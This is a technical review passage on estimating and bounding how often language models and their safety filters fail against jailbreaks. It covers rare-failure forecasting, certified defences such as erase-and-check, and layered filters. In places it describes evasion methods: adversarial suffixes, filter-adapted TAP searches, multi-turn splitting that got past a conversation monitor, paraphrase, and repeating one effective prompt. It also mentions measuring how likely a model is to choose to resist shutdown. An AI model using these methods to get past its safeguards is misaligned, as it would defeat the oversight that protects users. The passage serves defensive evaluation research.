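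He and colleagues object that outsiders can't measure how much computation a commercial model uses, and that the same amount of computation can allow very different numbers of calls. They count calls to the target and record the attacker's own model calls separately. On a commercial service, where repeated attacks can get an account suspended, calls to the target are probably the scarcer resource. When attackers run the target model on their own hardware, no one limits the calls, and the main constraint is computation.

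## Anthropic's forecasts of failures too rare to appear in a test

The tests described so far record only whether an attempt succeeded, so a prompt that nearly worked counts the same as one that never could. But a generator's output is partly random, and a prompt that gets a refusal on the first try may get a harmful answer on the five-hundredth. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this randomness to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they tried the method on the company's own generators, not on filters.

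### Three risks from one set of probabilities

The elicitation probability of a prompt is the chance that it produces the harmful output on a single random sample. If that chance is one in 1,000, a tester who sends the prompt once will almost always record a refusal. The tester can instead estimate the probability, a number between 0 and 1, by sending the prompt many times or by reading the probabilities the generator assigns to each word.

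Suppose that users send n prompts, with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Jones and colleagues define three measures of risk:

- Worst-query risk is the largest of the n probabilities.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output when users send each prompt once, which is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ).

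These measures can differ widely. If 10,000 prompts each have a probability of one in 10,000, the worst-query risk is 0.01% and no prompt comes near a 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%. If one prompt has a probability of 63% and the rest have a probability of zero, the aggregate risk is the same, but an attacker who finds that prompt can use it repeatedly.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) instead multiplies the average failure probability in a test by the expected number of queries. This is a first-order approximation that assumes queries are independent and attackers don't adapt. The average also leaves out any rarer and more dangerous prompts that the test didn't include, which are the ones Jones and colleagues want to forecast.

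### Fitting a line to the near misses

A test of 1,000 prompts shows roughly how high the elicitation probability of the one-in-1,000 prompt is. To forecast the one-in-100,000 prompt, Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the highest probabilities in the test. They first convert each probability into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, so any score the forecast produces converts back into a valid probability.

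Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The method assumes that among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative

This assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the chance of exceeding x is

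1 − e^(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

where μ sets the location and β the spread. When x is large, this is close to e^(−(x − μ)/β), and its logarithm is a straight line with slope −1/β. Jones and colleagues justify choosing the Gumbel type by analogy with training, where a language model's error falls predictably as developers spend more computation. Searching through more prompts, they suggest, is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy doesn't prove that the line is straight, so the method's support comes mainly from how well it forecasts.

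The fit uses only the ten highest scores in the test. The highest of M scores gets an estimated share of 1/(M + 1), the second highest gets 2/(M + 1), and so on. Ordinary least squares then gives a and b. With 1,000 prompts, the ten points run from about the top 1% to the top 0.1%.

The score that one prompt in n exceeds is the point where S = 1/n. Putting this into the line gives −log n = aψ + b, and therefore

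ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The equation printed by Jones and colleagues has log n − b in place of log n + b, which doesn't follow from the line before it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the formula with the correct sign. Converting the score back into a probability gives

−log p(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

Since a is negative, every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same fraction.

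Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the one-in-100 prompt has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the one-in-1,000 prompt has 10⁻³. Then −log p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91, and is forecast to fall by a quarter of its remaining value with each further tenfold increase in rarity.

| One prompt in | −log p | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% | test |
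| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% | test |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% | forecast |

For this line, a is about −8.0 and b is about −22.4. With the sign as printed, the formula would give 99% for the one-in-100,000 prompt and 97% for the one-in-100 prompt. The measured probability for the one-in-100 prompt is 0.01%, so anyone who checks the formula against the test data will notice the sign error.

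The forecast depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. If p itself kept rising tenfold at each step, it would reach 10% at one in 100,000 and 100% at one in a million. That curve and the one used for the forecast both fit the two measured points exactly.

The same line gives a forecast of aggregate risk. If users send 100,000 prompts once each, the riskiest 1% should produce about 0.54 harmful outputs on average. The chance of at least one is therefore about 42%, even though the worst single prompt produces a harmful output only about 2% of the time. Jones and colleagues calculate aggregate risk by simulation, using the test for the probabilities of ordinary prompts and the line for those of the rarest prompts.

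### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model without refusal training write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances. After removing prompts that already contained the key part of the answer, they drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. They made these forecasts for two Claude models and the base version of each.

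Sampling enough answers to measure such small probabilities would have taken too much computation, so Anthropic's researchers usually calculated the probability that the generator would write one particular harmful sentence. For behaviour frequency, they used the probability of a key word within that sentence. Their baseline, which they call the log-normal method, fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the test instead of fitting a line to the top ten.

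| Forecast | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Yet 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 2,500. A developer can't tell in advance which forecasts will be within a factor of ten.

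The average error in worst-query risk fell from a factor of about 105 with 100 test prompts to about 22 with 1,000. But the log-normal method barely improved, because most of the extra prompts are ordinary and contain little information about the extremes.

The probability of one exact sentence is a poor estimate of the probability of a harmful answer, since a generator can give the same information in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 to 500 answers to each prompt, counted those that contained the key word, and forecast the worst-query risk for up to 10,000 prompts. The average error was 17 percentage points according to the main text and 12 according to the appendix. Assuming that the worst prompt in the test would remain the worst gave an error of 29 points.

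In some cases the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set. The method forecast this in 75% of those cases. That figure leaves out false alarms, because it covers only cases where the rise happened.

The method also did reasonably well on ordinary use. Jones and colleagues wrote roughly 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting a shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method.

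A red team could use such forecasts to decide how to spend its budget. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues forecast whether a cheap model writing many attack prompts would find a more effective one than an expensive model writing fewer. The forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

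### Why the forecast isn't an upper bound

The forecasts of worst-query risk fell below the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. A 95% upper confidence bound should fall below the true value in at most 5% of tests. Jones and colleagues don't present the forecasts as bounds, and they list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to be made.

Without an assumption about the shape of the tail, a test supports a much weaker statement. For 1,000 random prompts, the clean-test formula gives 95% confidence that at most 0.30% of all prompts have a higher elicitation probability than the highest one in the test. Any estimate of how much higher those probabilities are, or of the elicitation probability of the one-in-100,000 prompt, depends entirely on the fitted line.

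Jones and colleagues forecast the level that one prompt in n exceeds. The highest of n random prompts exceeds that level 63% of the time, so even an exact forecast would underestimate the worst prompt in 63% of deployments, rather than the half that they say to expect from an unbiased method. An underestimate rate of 34% suggests that the fitted lines tended to be too high.

Schwarzer and Niekum explain why in the most direct later study of the method, published in May 2026. They split the forecast error into parts, one of which is noise in the ranking. The method treats the top prompt among 1,000 as a one-in-1,001 prompt, but by luck it may be much rarer or more common. With ten points and the usual way of assigning shares, this noise pushes forecasts upwards on average. A different way of assigning shares can remove this bias, but not the scatter.

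A second source of error is curvature. If the true tail bends away from a straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low, depending on which way it bends. The last source of error, and the most important for safety, is a rare kind of prompt that is much more dangerous than the rest. If the test happens to contain none of these prompts, the line describes only the milder ones and the forecast is too low.

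Schwarzer and Niekum found that this happens with real prompts. They took user messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050 others, a set only about eight times as large, and got a probability about 60 times too small.

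Jones and colleagues had mostly seen overestimates. Their prompts for each substance came from one model following one set of instructions, so even a small test probably contained most of the kinds of prompt in the larger set. Real users' prompts are more varied, and attackers have a reason to look for kinds the developer hasn't tried.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. A version that changed the model as little as possible cut the error on the toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2. They warn that a model trained against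 a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, and recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

### Sending the same prompt thousands of times

All of these forecasts require elicitation probabilities, and the direct way to measure one is to send the same prompt many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT without adding any attack technique. They sampled 10,000 answers to each request from five small, openly available models. For comparison, they recorded the single answer each model gives when it always picks the most likely next word.

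| Model | Harmful requests answered, most likely answer only | Answered at least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model will refuse every time. However, these counts are very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. Even if the model never gave a harmful answer, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests. Assuming the judge's false alarms were spread evenly, their rate for Olmo-3-7B can have been at most about one in 50,000. The other models' results put a looser limit on this rate.

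Angell and colleagues also found a cheaper way to estimate small probabilities. If a prompt's elicitation probability is one in 10,000, a tester who samples 500 answers will see no harmful ones 95% of the time. They instead alter the model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse, and sample from this unsafe version. They then weight each harmful answer by

probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

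If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original model to write a given harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a success. Averaging these values over all the samples, with harmless answers counted as zero, estimates how often the original model writes harmful answers. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, but it requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on a commercial system.

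These estimates took less computation, so Angell and colleagues could compare different wordings of the same request. They had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. The rewrites often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the probability went from less than one in a million to 19%. A low probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence about the request as a whole.

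They then used 30% of the rewrites to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and reported that the forecasts were reliable. This test is easier than the one Jones and colleagues used, because the larger set was only 2.3 times the size of the smaller one and a random split leaves almost every request with versions in both. The result supports forecasts about new wordings of familiar requests more than forecasts about new requests.

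The judge can also add randomness. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of Qualcomm, tested four attack methods on five open models and varied how many harmful verdicts in a row an attack needed to count as a success. Requiring ten verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts, so they attribute it entirely to the judge. Some of their rates are based on only ten prompts, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

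If a generator always gives the same borderline answer and the judge flags it half the time, the tester will record an elicitation probability of 50%. The true value is 0% or 100%, depending on whether the answer counts as harmful. A judge that always gives the same verdict on the same answer avoids this problem, but it may make the same mistake every time.

Forecasts can also extend the number of tries per request instead of the number of prompts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* assumes that the chance of success on each try varies between requests according to a beta distribution. For large numbers of tries, this leads to

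success within N tries = 1 − (1 − success within n tries) × (n/N)^α

where α comes from fitting the distribution to the test results. If attackers have succeeded on 60% of requests within 100 tries and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 84%. The average error of such forecasts from 100 tries to 1,000 was 1.66 percentage points according to the abstract and 1.25 according to the introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The formula assumes that every request has some chance of success, so with enough tries its forecast always approaches 100%.

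### Attackers who adapt and filters that don't vary

Jones and colleagues assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts, and they study only attackers who don't adapt. Adaptive attackers violate this assumption because they use each failure to choose the next prompt.

Repeated use of a single prompt is enough to make the forecast wrong. In the worked example, the best of 100,000 prompts succeeds about 2% of the time. An attacker who finds that prompt and keeps sending it has a 50% chance of at least one success after 35 tries and a 95% chance after about 150. If 1,000 of the 100,000 attempts are copies of that prompt, they should produce about 20 harmful outputs. If nobody repeats a prompt, the top 1% of prompts should produce about 0.5 harmful outputs in total.

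In Schwarzer and Niekum's password game, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83 when the test contained only the mildest family of attack prompts and the deployment set contained the others. Their training method still worked, but it needed samples of the stronger attacks. A developer who has such samples can include them in the test anyway.

A safety filter that applies a fixed rule to the prompt gives the same verdict every time, so a blocked prompt has an elicitation probability of exactly zero, and sending it a thousand times counts as only one trial. Its score ψ is minus infinity. If the filter blocks every prompt in the test, the developer has no finite scores to fit a line to and is left with the clean-test bound. The first prompt that gets past the filter may then have a high probability of success, with no near misses in the test to warn the developer.

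A fixed rule at the output stage is less of an obstacle to forecasting. The generator writes a different answer each time, so the filter may block 999 answers to a prompt and miss the thousandth. The whole system's elicitation probability is then small but not zero, and repeated sampling can measure it.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when it is set to pick the most likely word each time. Monteuuis and colleagues used that setting to send 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models through Anthropic's commercial service. The answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Sonnet 4.6. A filter that is itself a language model could vary in the same way, and repeating a blocked prompt might then eventually get it past the filter.

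If a filter's verdicts really are fixed, the developer could extrapolate from its internal score instead. The distance between that score and the blocking threshold shows how close each harmful prompt came to getting through. The forecasting method doesn't require a probability, and Schwarzer and Niekum also applied it to a simulated agent in a maze, scoring each layout by how far the agent fell short of the best possible result. Neither they nor Jones and colleagues report testing it on a safety filter, so a developer would first have to check whether the highest scores from a filter also follow a straight line.

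## Erase-and-check, a filter with a proven bound

A proof that covers every attack of a defined kind can put an upper limit on how well the best such attack would do, which testing can't. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, a filter with such a proof. The guarantee covers any attack that only adds a limited number of tokens to a harmful request, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

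### How erasing tokens defeats an added suffix

Kumar and colleagues were responding to attacks such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which searches for a string of tokens to add to the end of a harmful request so that the generator answers it. The string often looks like gibberish, and it can also make filters miss the request. One of their own filters, a small classifier built on the language model DistilBERT, detected all 120 harmful requests in a test. When they adapted the attack to this filter, adding 12 tokens reduced its detection rate to zero.

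Erase-and-check runs an ordinary filter, called the base filter, on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed d tokens. It blocks the prompt if the base filter flags any of these d + 1 versions.

Suppose that "reveal the secret soup recipe" is a forbidden request, that each word is one token, and that an attacker adds "lamp seven orchard". With d = 4, the base filter checks five versions:

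1. reveal the secret soup recipe lamp seven orchard
2. reveal the secret soup recipe lamp seven
3. reveal the secret soup recipe lamp
4. reveal the secret soup recipe
5. reveal the secret soup

The fourth version is the original request. If the base filter flags that request by itself, erase-and-check blocks the prompt, whatever three words the attacker chose. The same reasoning works for any suffix of up to d tokens, so for every such attack

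detection rate under attack ≥ base filter's detection rate on unmodified requests

A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than 10^89 suffixes of 20 tokens. The proof covers all of them, so the developer doesn't have to test any. The proof also holds for a base filter whose outputs vary at random, if "detection rate" means the probability of detection.

Many certified defences take a majority vote among altered copies of the input, which protects against errors in both directions. Kumar and colleagues instead block a prompt if any copy is flagged, because attackers have no reason to make a harmless prompt look harmful. They show that a majority vote over the same copies couldn't certify suffixes longer than d/2.

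### The sample behind the guarantee

The proof only guarantees that erase-and-check detects harmful requests with an adversarial suffix at least as often as the base filter detects the same requests without one, so the developer still has to measure the base filter's detection rate on a sample. If the base filter detects 460 of 500 randomly chosen harmful requests, the observed rate is 92% and the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson lower bound is about 90%. Up to about 10% of such requests could get past erase-and-check. This bound holds for every suffix covered by the proof at once, so the developer doesn't need to correct for the number of possible attacks.

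Kumar and colleagues tried two base filters. One was Llama 2, which they instructed to label requests as harmful or not. It detected 92% of the 520 AdvBench requests. Because its verdicts vary, they drew 60,000 samples from those requests, which put the error in its average detection rate below one percentage point with 99.9% confidence. That margin applies only to these 520 requests, because sampling them repeatedly provides no information about others. For other requests, the lower bound on the detection rate is still about 90%.

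The DistilBERT filter was trained on 400 of the AdvBench requests and tested on the other 120. It detected all 120, which gives a lower bound of 97.5% on its detection rate if the requests are independent. AdvBench contains some requests in several wordings, so the test requests may closely resemble training requests, and the true rate for new requests could be lower.

The miss rate of up to 10% applies even if the attacker finds the best possible suffix for every request, so this bound stays valid when somebody publishes a better search method, unlike the bounds from Anthropic's bug bounties. The 0.57% bound from a test in which the filter caught all 520 attack prompts is much lower, but it applies only to attempts like those in the test. If the developer changes the base filter, they only need to measure its detection rate on unmodified requests again to renew the erase-and-check guarantee.

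### The price in false alarms and time

Every extra check is another chance to flag a harmless prompt. With d = 20, the base filter makes 21 checks. If each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, erase-and-check flags 1 − 0.999^21, or about 2.1%, of harmless prompts. But the checked versions of a prompt share most of their text, so their errors tend to coincide and the overall false-alarm rate should be lower.

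Cutting off the end of a harmless prompt can also make it look harmful. Removing the last two words of "How do I kill a Python process" leaves "How do I kill a". Kumar and colleagues accounted for this by including shortened harmless prompts in DistilBERT's training data and by telling Llama 2 to label incomplete requests as not harmful.

When erasing up to 20 tokens from the end of each prompt, the Llama 2 version passed 97% of 520 harmless prompts and the DistilBERT version passed 98% of 120. ChatGPT wrote these prompts, which averaged about 15 tokens and covered subjects such as supply and demand. Real users send longer messages and ask about more sensitive subjects, so the false-alarm rate in use could be considerably higher.

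The number of checks grows much faster if the attacker can add tokens anywhere in the prompt. The filter then has to remove every possible block of up to d tokens, which takes roughly n × d checks for a prompt of n tokens. For k separate blocks the number grows as (nd)^k, and for d scattered tokens as n^d. For a prompt that is 100 tokens long with the attacker's additions included, the counts are:

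| What the attacker may add | Versions to check | False alarms at 0.1% per check, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 | 2.1% |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1,811 | 84% |
| Two blocks of up to 20 tokens each | about 1.3 million | almost 100% |
| Up to 6 scattered tokens | about 1.3 billion | almost 100% |

In Kumar and colleagues' test of single blocks, the DistilBERT version passed 98.3% of harmless prompts. It took 0.02 seconds per prompt without erasing, 0.28 seconds when erasing blocks of up to 10 tokens, and 0.30 seconds for blocks of up to 20 or 30. The time levelled off because the prompts were so short that there was nothing more to erase, and a typical prompt needed only about 100 checks. When the erased tokens were scattered, the time rose from 0.32 seconds for two tokens to 28 seconds for six. The Llama 2 version was up to 40 times slower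 in the single-block test, and Kumar and colleagues tested it only with blocks of up to 12 tokens.

Checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions still detected more than 90% of attacks with suffixes of up to 20 tokens, and took less than 0.03 seconds. But this loses the guarantee, because the original request is among the versions checked only 30% of the time. The detection rate is probably higher than 30% because the filter also recognises requests with a few stray tokens left on the end.

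### Attacks outside the certificate

An attacker who knows that d is 20 can add 21 tokens. The filter may still detect the request, but the proof no longer applies. For suffixes, a developer can raise d with fairly little extra computation.

Paraphrase is a harder problem, because the guarantee requires the original request to be in the prompt. A reworded request is in effect a new request, which the base filter may or may not detect. If the filter has an independent 8% chance of missing each wording, an attacker who tries ten has a 57% chance of getting at least one through. Attackers can also choose the requests that work, whereas the certified rate is an average over a sample of requests.

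*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested erase-and-check on 100 jailbreak prompts that rely on framing such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios. On average across six openly available models, 13.33% of the prompts succeeded without a filter and 13.16% succeeded with erase-and-check, whether it could remove 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. The filter also gave the same verdict on every version of a given prompt, as expected when there is no suffix to remove.

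The exact figures are doubtful. A filter that only blocks prompts can't make attacks more successful, yet the success rate against one model rose from 0% to 11%, so something besides the filter must have differed between the runs. Pratap and colleagues also report 91 successful jailbreaks that erase-and-check should have blocked, because every version was classified as unsafe. Still, erasing more tokens brought no benefit, which fits the theory.

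If an attacker splits a request into several harmless messages, removing tokens from any one of them never exposes a harmful request. When Pratap and colleagues split requests over four turns, an average of 42.1% of attacks succeeded, and some succeeded even against the four models that had refused all 100 single prompts. A monitor reviewed the whole conversation after each turn, a different safeguard from erase-and-check, and it missed 87.9% of the successful attacks.

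The certificate also applies only to text. It covers attacks that add a few tokens to a written request, not attacks that put the request in a picture or a recording, and the base filter's detection rate on written requests doesn't carry over to those formats.

### A bound from the training data

To calculate their guarantee, Kumar and colleagues need harmful requests from outside the filter's training data. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on adversarial risk that needs only the training data. It defines an adversarial region around each data point, containing every altered version an attacker could produce. The model fails on a point if it gets any version in the region wrong, and adversarial risk is the probability of failing on a new random point. Like the erase-and-check guarantee, the bound holds even against an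 attacker who always finds the best permitted change.

The bound depends on a count called the adversarial complexity, s. To make the model more robust, the developer may train it on a few altered versions of each point. Of the N training points, s is the number that meet at least one of these conditions:

- The trained model gets some version in the point's adversarial region wrong.
- The model gets one of the versions used in training wrong.
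- One of the versions used in training lies exactly on the boundary between right and wrong.

Points on the boundary count because the model has adjusted itself to fit them, so a model with many such points may do worse on new data. With probability at least 1 − β over the choice of training data, the adversarial risk is at most ε(s), where

ε(s) ≤ [s + 2√(s + 1) × (√ln(s + 1) + 4 + √ln(1/β)) + ln(1/β)] / N

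For large N, this approaches s/N, the share of training points that count. The formula is simplified. The exact value of ε(s) comes from a polynomial equation and is much lower for small samples. With N = 500, s = 24 and β = 0.0001, the formula gives 24% and the exact bound is 11%. A separate test of 500 points with 24 failures would give about 9.5% at the same confidence, so the training data give nearly as tight a bound without any extra data.

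Those values come from an example in which the model predicts a range for a number. Training on altered versions reduced s to 7 and the upper bound to 5.5%, but made the predicted range 13% wider. Campi and colleagues also used 1,350 measurements from flights of a scale-model NASA aircraft. The upper bound for the model without robust training was 12.0%. They used four other flights to estimate its actual risk at 7.6%.

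The theorem requires the training points to be independent draws from the data distribution, which can have any shape. The model must also come from a convex optimisation problem, in which any solution that can't be improved by small changes is the best overall. Finally, an altered version used in training must have zero probability of landing exactly on the boundary of any given model. Campi and colleagues say this last assumption is harder to satisfy for classifiers, though they expect that an existing workaround can be adapted.

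The theorem doesn't yet apply to filters like the two that Kumar and colleagues used, because safety filters are classifiers and training a language model isn't a convex problem. The developer would also have to check the whole adversarial region around each training point, which is feasible for small numerical changes but not for every possible rewording of a request.

Campi and colleagues extend the bound to distribution shift. If the inputs in use differ from the training data by an average distance of at most μ, the risk in use is at most

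ε(s) + μ/R

where R is the radius of the adversarial regions used to calculate s. The extra term is there because at most a share μ/R of inputs can have moved further than R. In a geometric example with 500 points, the bound was 20.9%, while the most harmful shift that they constructed produced a risk of 11.8%. To use this for attack prompts, a developer would have to know in advance how far attackers will depart from the training data.

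### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

Several newer certificates build on SmoothLLM. This defence makes N copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, gets an answer to every copy and takes a majority vote. Suppose the changes break the attack in each copy independently with probability α. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the attack fails in at least half of them 99.4% of the time. With α = 0.3, the figure is only 15%, so voting protects less well than a single altered copy, which would stop the attack 30% of the time.

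The original SmoothLLM certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that success rates instead decline exponentially as more characters change. It assumes only that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε. This is more realistic, but the developer has to estimate ε from known attacks, so the guarantee again depends partly on which attacks people have tried.

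*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that randomly removes parts of the prompt and trains the model to handle the gaps. Its certificate covers attacks that change a limited number of positions in the prompt. On Llama 3, the defense cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. It kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless tasks, compared with 74.3% for methods that alter characters. The 1.2% is a test result for those attacks, not a certified limit.

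In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) looked for guarantees in ordinary classifiers. They trained three classifiers to detect toxic text and recorded how each one internally represented 10,000 toxic examples as lists of numbers. Treating each list as a point, they drew a box around the points and calculated the lowest score that the classifier's last layer could give anywhere inside it. If that score were above the blocking threshold, it would prove that the last layer flags everything in the box.

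None of the three classifiers passed, whether Kezins and colleagues used one box or several smaller ones. With a single box around all the examples, failure was unavoidable because some examples already scored far below the threshold. The researchers also fitted a probability distribution to the points and calculated how much of it lay above the threshold. The share was 90% for the classifier built on GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT. Lowering the threshold raised BERT's share to 100%, but BERT then also flagged 59 of 100 harmless examples.

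These percentages depend on how well the fitted distribution describes real toxic text. The Llama classifier caught all 100 toxic examples in a separate test, so its 80% may partly reflect a poor fit. The method also checks only the last layer and can't identify which texts produce the internal representations it certifies.

For images, certificates usually guarantee that a classifier's label stays the same within a small distance of the original, measured in pixel values. Kumar and colleagues describe randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image, as the most successful such method. An image filter with this kind of certificate would resist faint noise that an attacker adds to a forbidden picture. But a generator can draw the same forbidden scene in many ways that differ in almost every pixel, and the certificate for one picture doesn't cover the others.

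## Systems with several filters, in text and in image generation

Erase-and-check strengthens a single filter, but many products use several filters to check both the request and the answer. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the whole chain of input filter, generator and output filter, because earlier evaluations of attacks had focused on the generator alone.

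### Ten attacks against six filters

Xin and colleagues applied ten published attack methods to 417 harmful prompts, using seven generators ranging from small open models to GPT-4o. They ran six filters on the prompts, and all but GradSafe on the answers as well. To measure false alarms, they paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic.

| Filter | Plain harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | TAP prompts flagged | CodeChameleon prompts flagged |
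|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation API | 77% | 5% | 71% | 3% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% | 87% | 43% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 27% | 100% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 89% | 0% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 99% | 99% |

The last two columns come from attacks on Mistral-7B, a small open model. TAP uses a language model to reword the request, while CodeChameleon presents it as a programming task. GradSafe flagged most of the TAP prompts and none of the CodeChameleon ones, and InjecGuard did nearly the opposite. A filter's miss rate therefore means little unless the attack is stated.

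Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every technique they tried. PromptGuard shouldn't count towards that conclusion, because at the threshold they used, it flagged every harmless prompt too. Most of the remaining support comes from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that they asked whether a text was harmful. For every attack and generator, at most 9% of cases got past o3's checks of both the prompt and the answer. But o3 also flagged 14% of the harmless prompts, and it cost about one US cent per sample.

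A developer can't know in advance which filter will catch the next attack, so to benefit from "at least one filter", they would have to run them all and block whatever any of them flags. The five filters other than PromptGuard would together block between 14% of harmless prompts (if their errors overlapped completely) and 43% (if they never overlapped). If the errors were independent, the figure would be 36%. These harmless prompts were chosen to resemble harmful ones (one asks for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved), so ordinary traffic should cause fewer false alarms. The rates for single filters are also uncertain, because a chart in the same paper implies 2% for GradSafe instead of 12%.

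The paper's pass rates can also overstate how often attacks succeed, because a case passes if the filter flags neither the prompt nor the answer, even if the answer is a refusal. With one attack on Llama 2, 57% of cases passed OpenAI's filter, but only 17% of the attacks produced a harmful answer without a filter, so the attack success rate with the filter can't be above 17%. Some printed pass rates are also impossible. In one row for GPT-4-Turbo, the filter flags 57% of the prompts, so at most 43% of cases could pass, but the paper reports 50%.

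### An attacker who reacts to the filter

In the main experiments, the attacks targeted the generator, and the filters only checked the results. The detection rates therefore apply to attackers who don't know about the filters or don't respond when blocked.

In one small test of an attack adapted to the filter, Xin and colleagues changed TAP so that it counted an attempt as a success only if the answer also passed OpenAI's filter, and otherwise kept searching. TAP succeeded against Mistral-7B 97.6% of the time without the filter. With the filter, the standard version succeeded 28.4% of the time and the adapted version 88.3%. The filter therefore lowered the success rate by 69 percentage points for the standard version but by only 9 points for the adapted one.

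The adapted version needed 3.4 rounds of search on average instead of 2.0. Xin and colleagues take this as evidence that filters make attacks more work, which is true, but 1.4 more rounds is little extra work for a program. The test covered only one attack, one generator and one filter, and that filter wasn't the strongest of the six. An adapted search might do much worse against o3. Still, 28.4% can't be an upper bound on the success of attackers who react to being blocked.

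*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026, AAAI) reports that an attack aimed at each layer in turn had a 71% success rate against a system that had blocked every attempt by an attack not designed for its filters.

### Why miss rates can't simply be multiplied

Suppose that one filter misses 10% of harmful prompts and another misses 5%. Multiplying the two gives a joint miss rate of 0.5%, but only if the misses are independent. If every prompt that gets past the better filter also gets past the other one, the joint rate is 5%, and the weaker filter adds no protection. For miss rates a and b, the possible range is

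max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(a, b)

The position within this range depends on how strongly the misses are correlated. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation for two filters that check the same prompt:

joint miss rate = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

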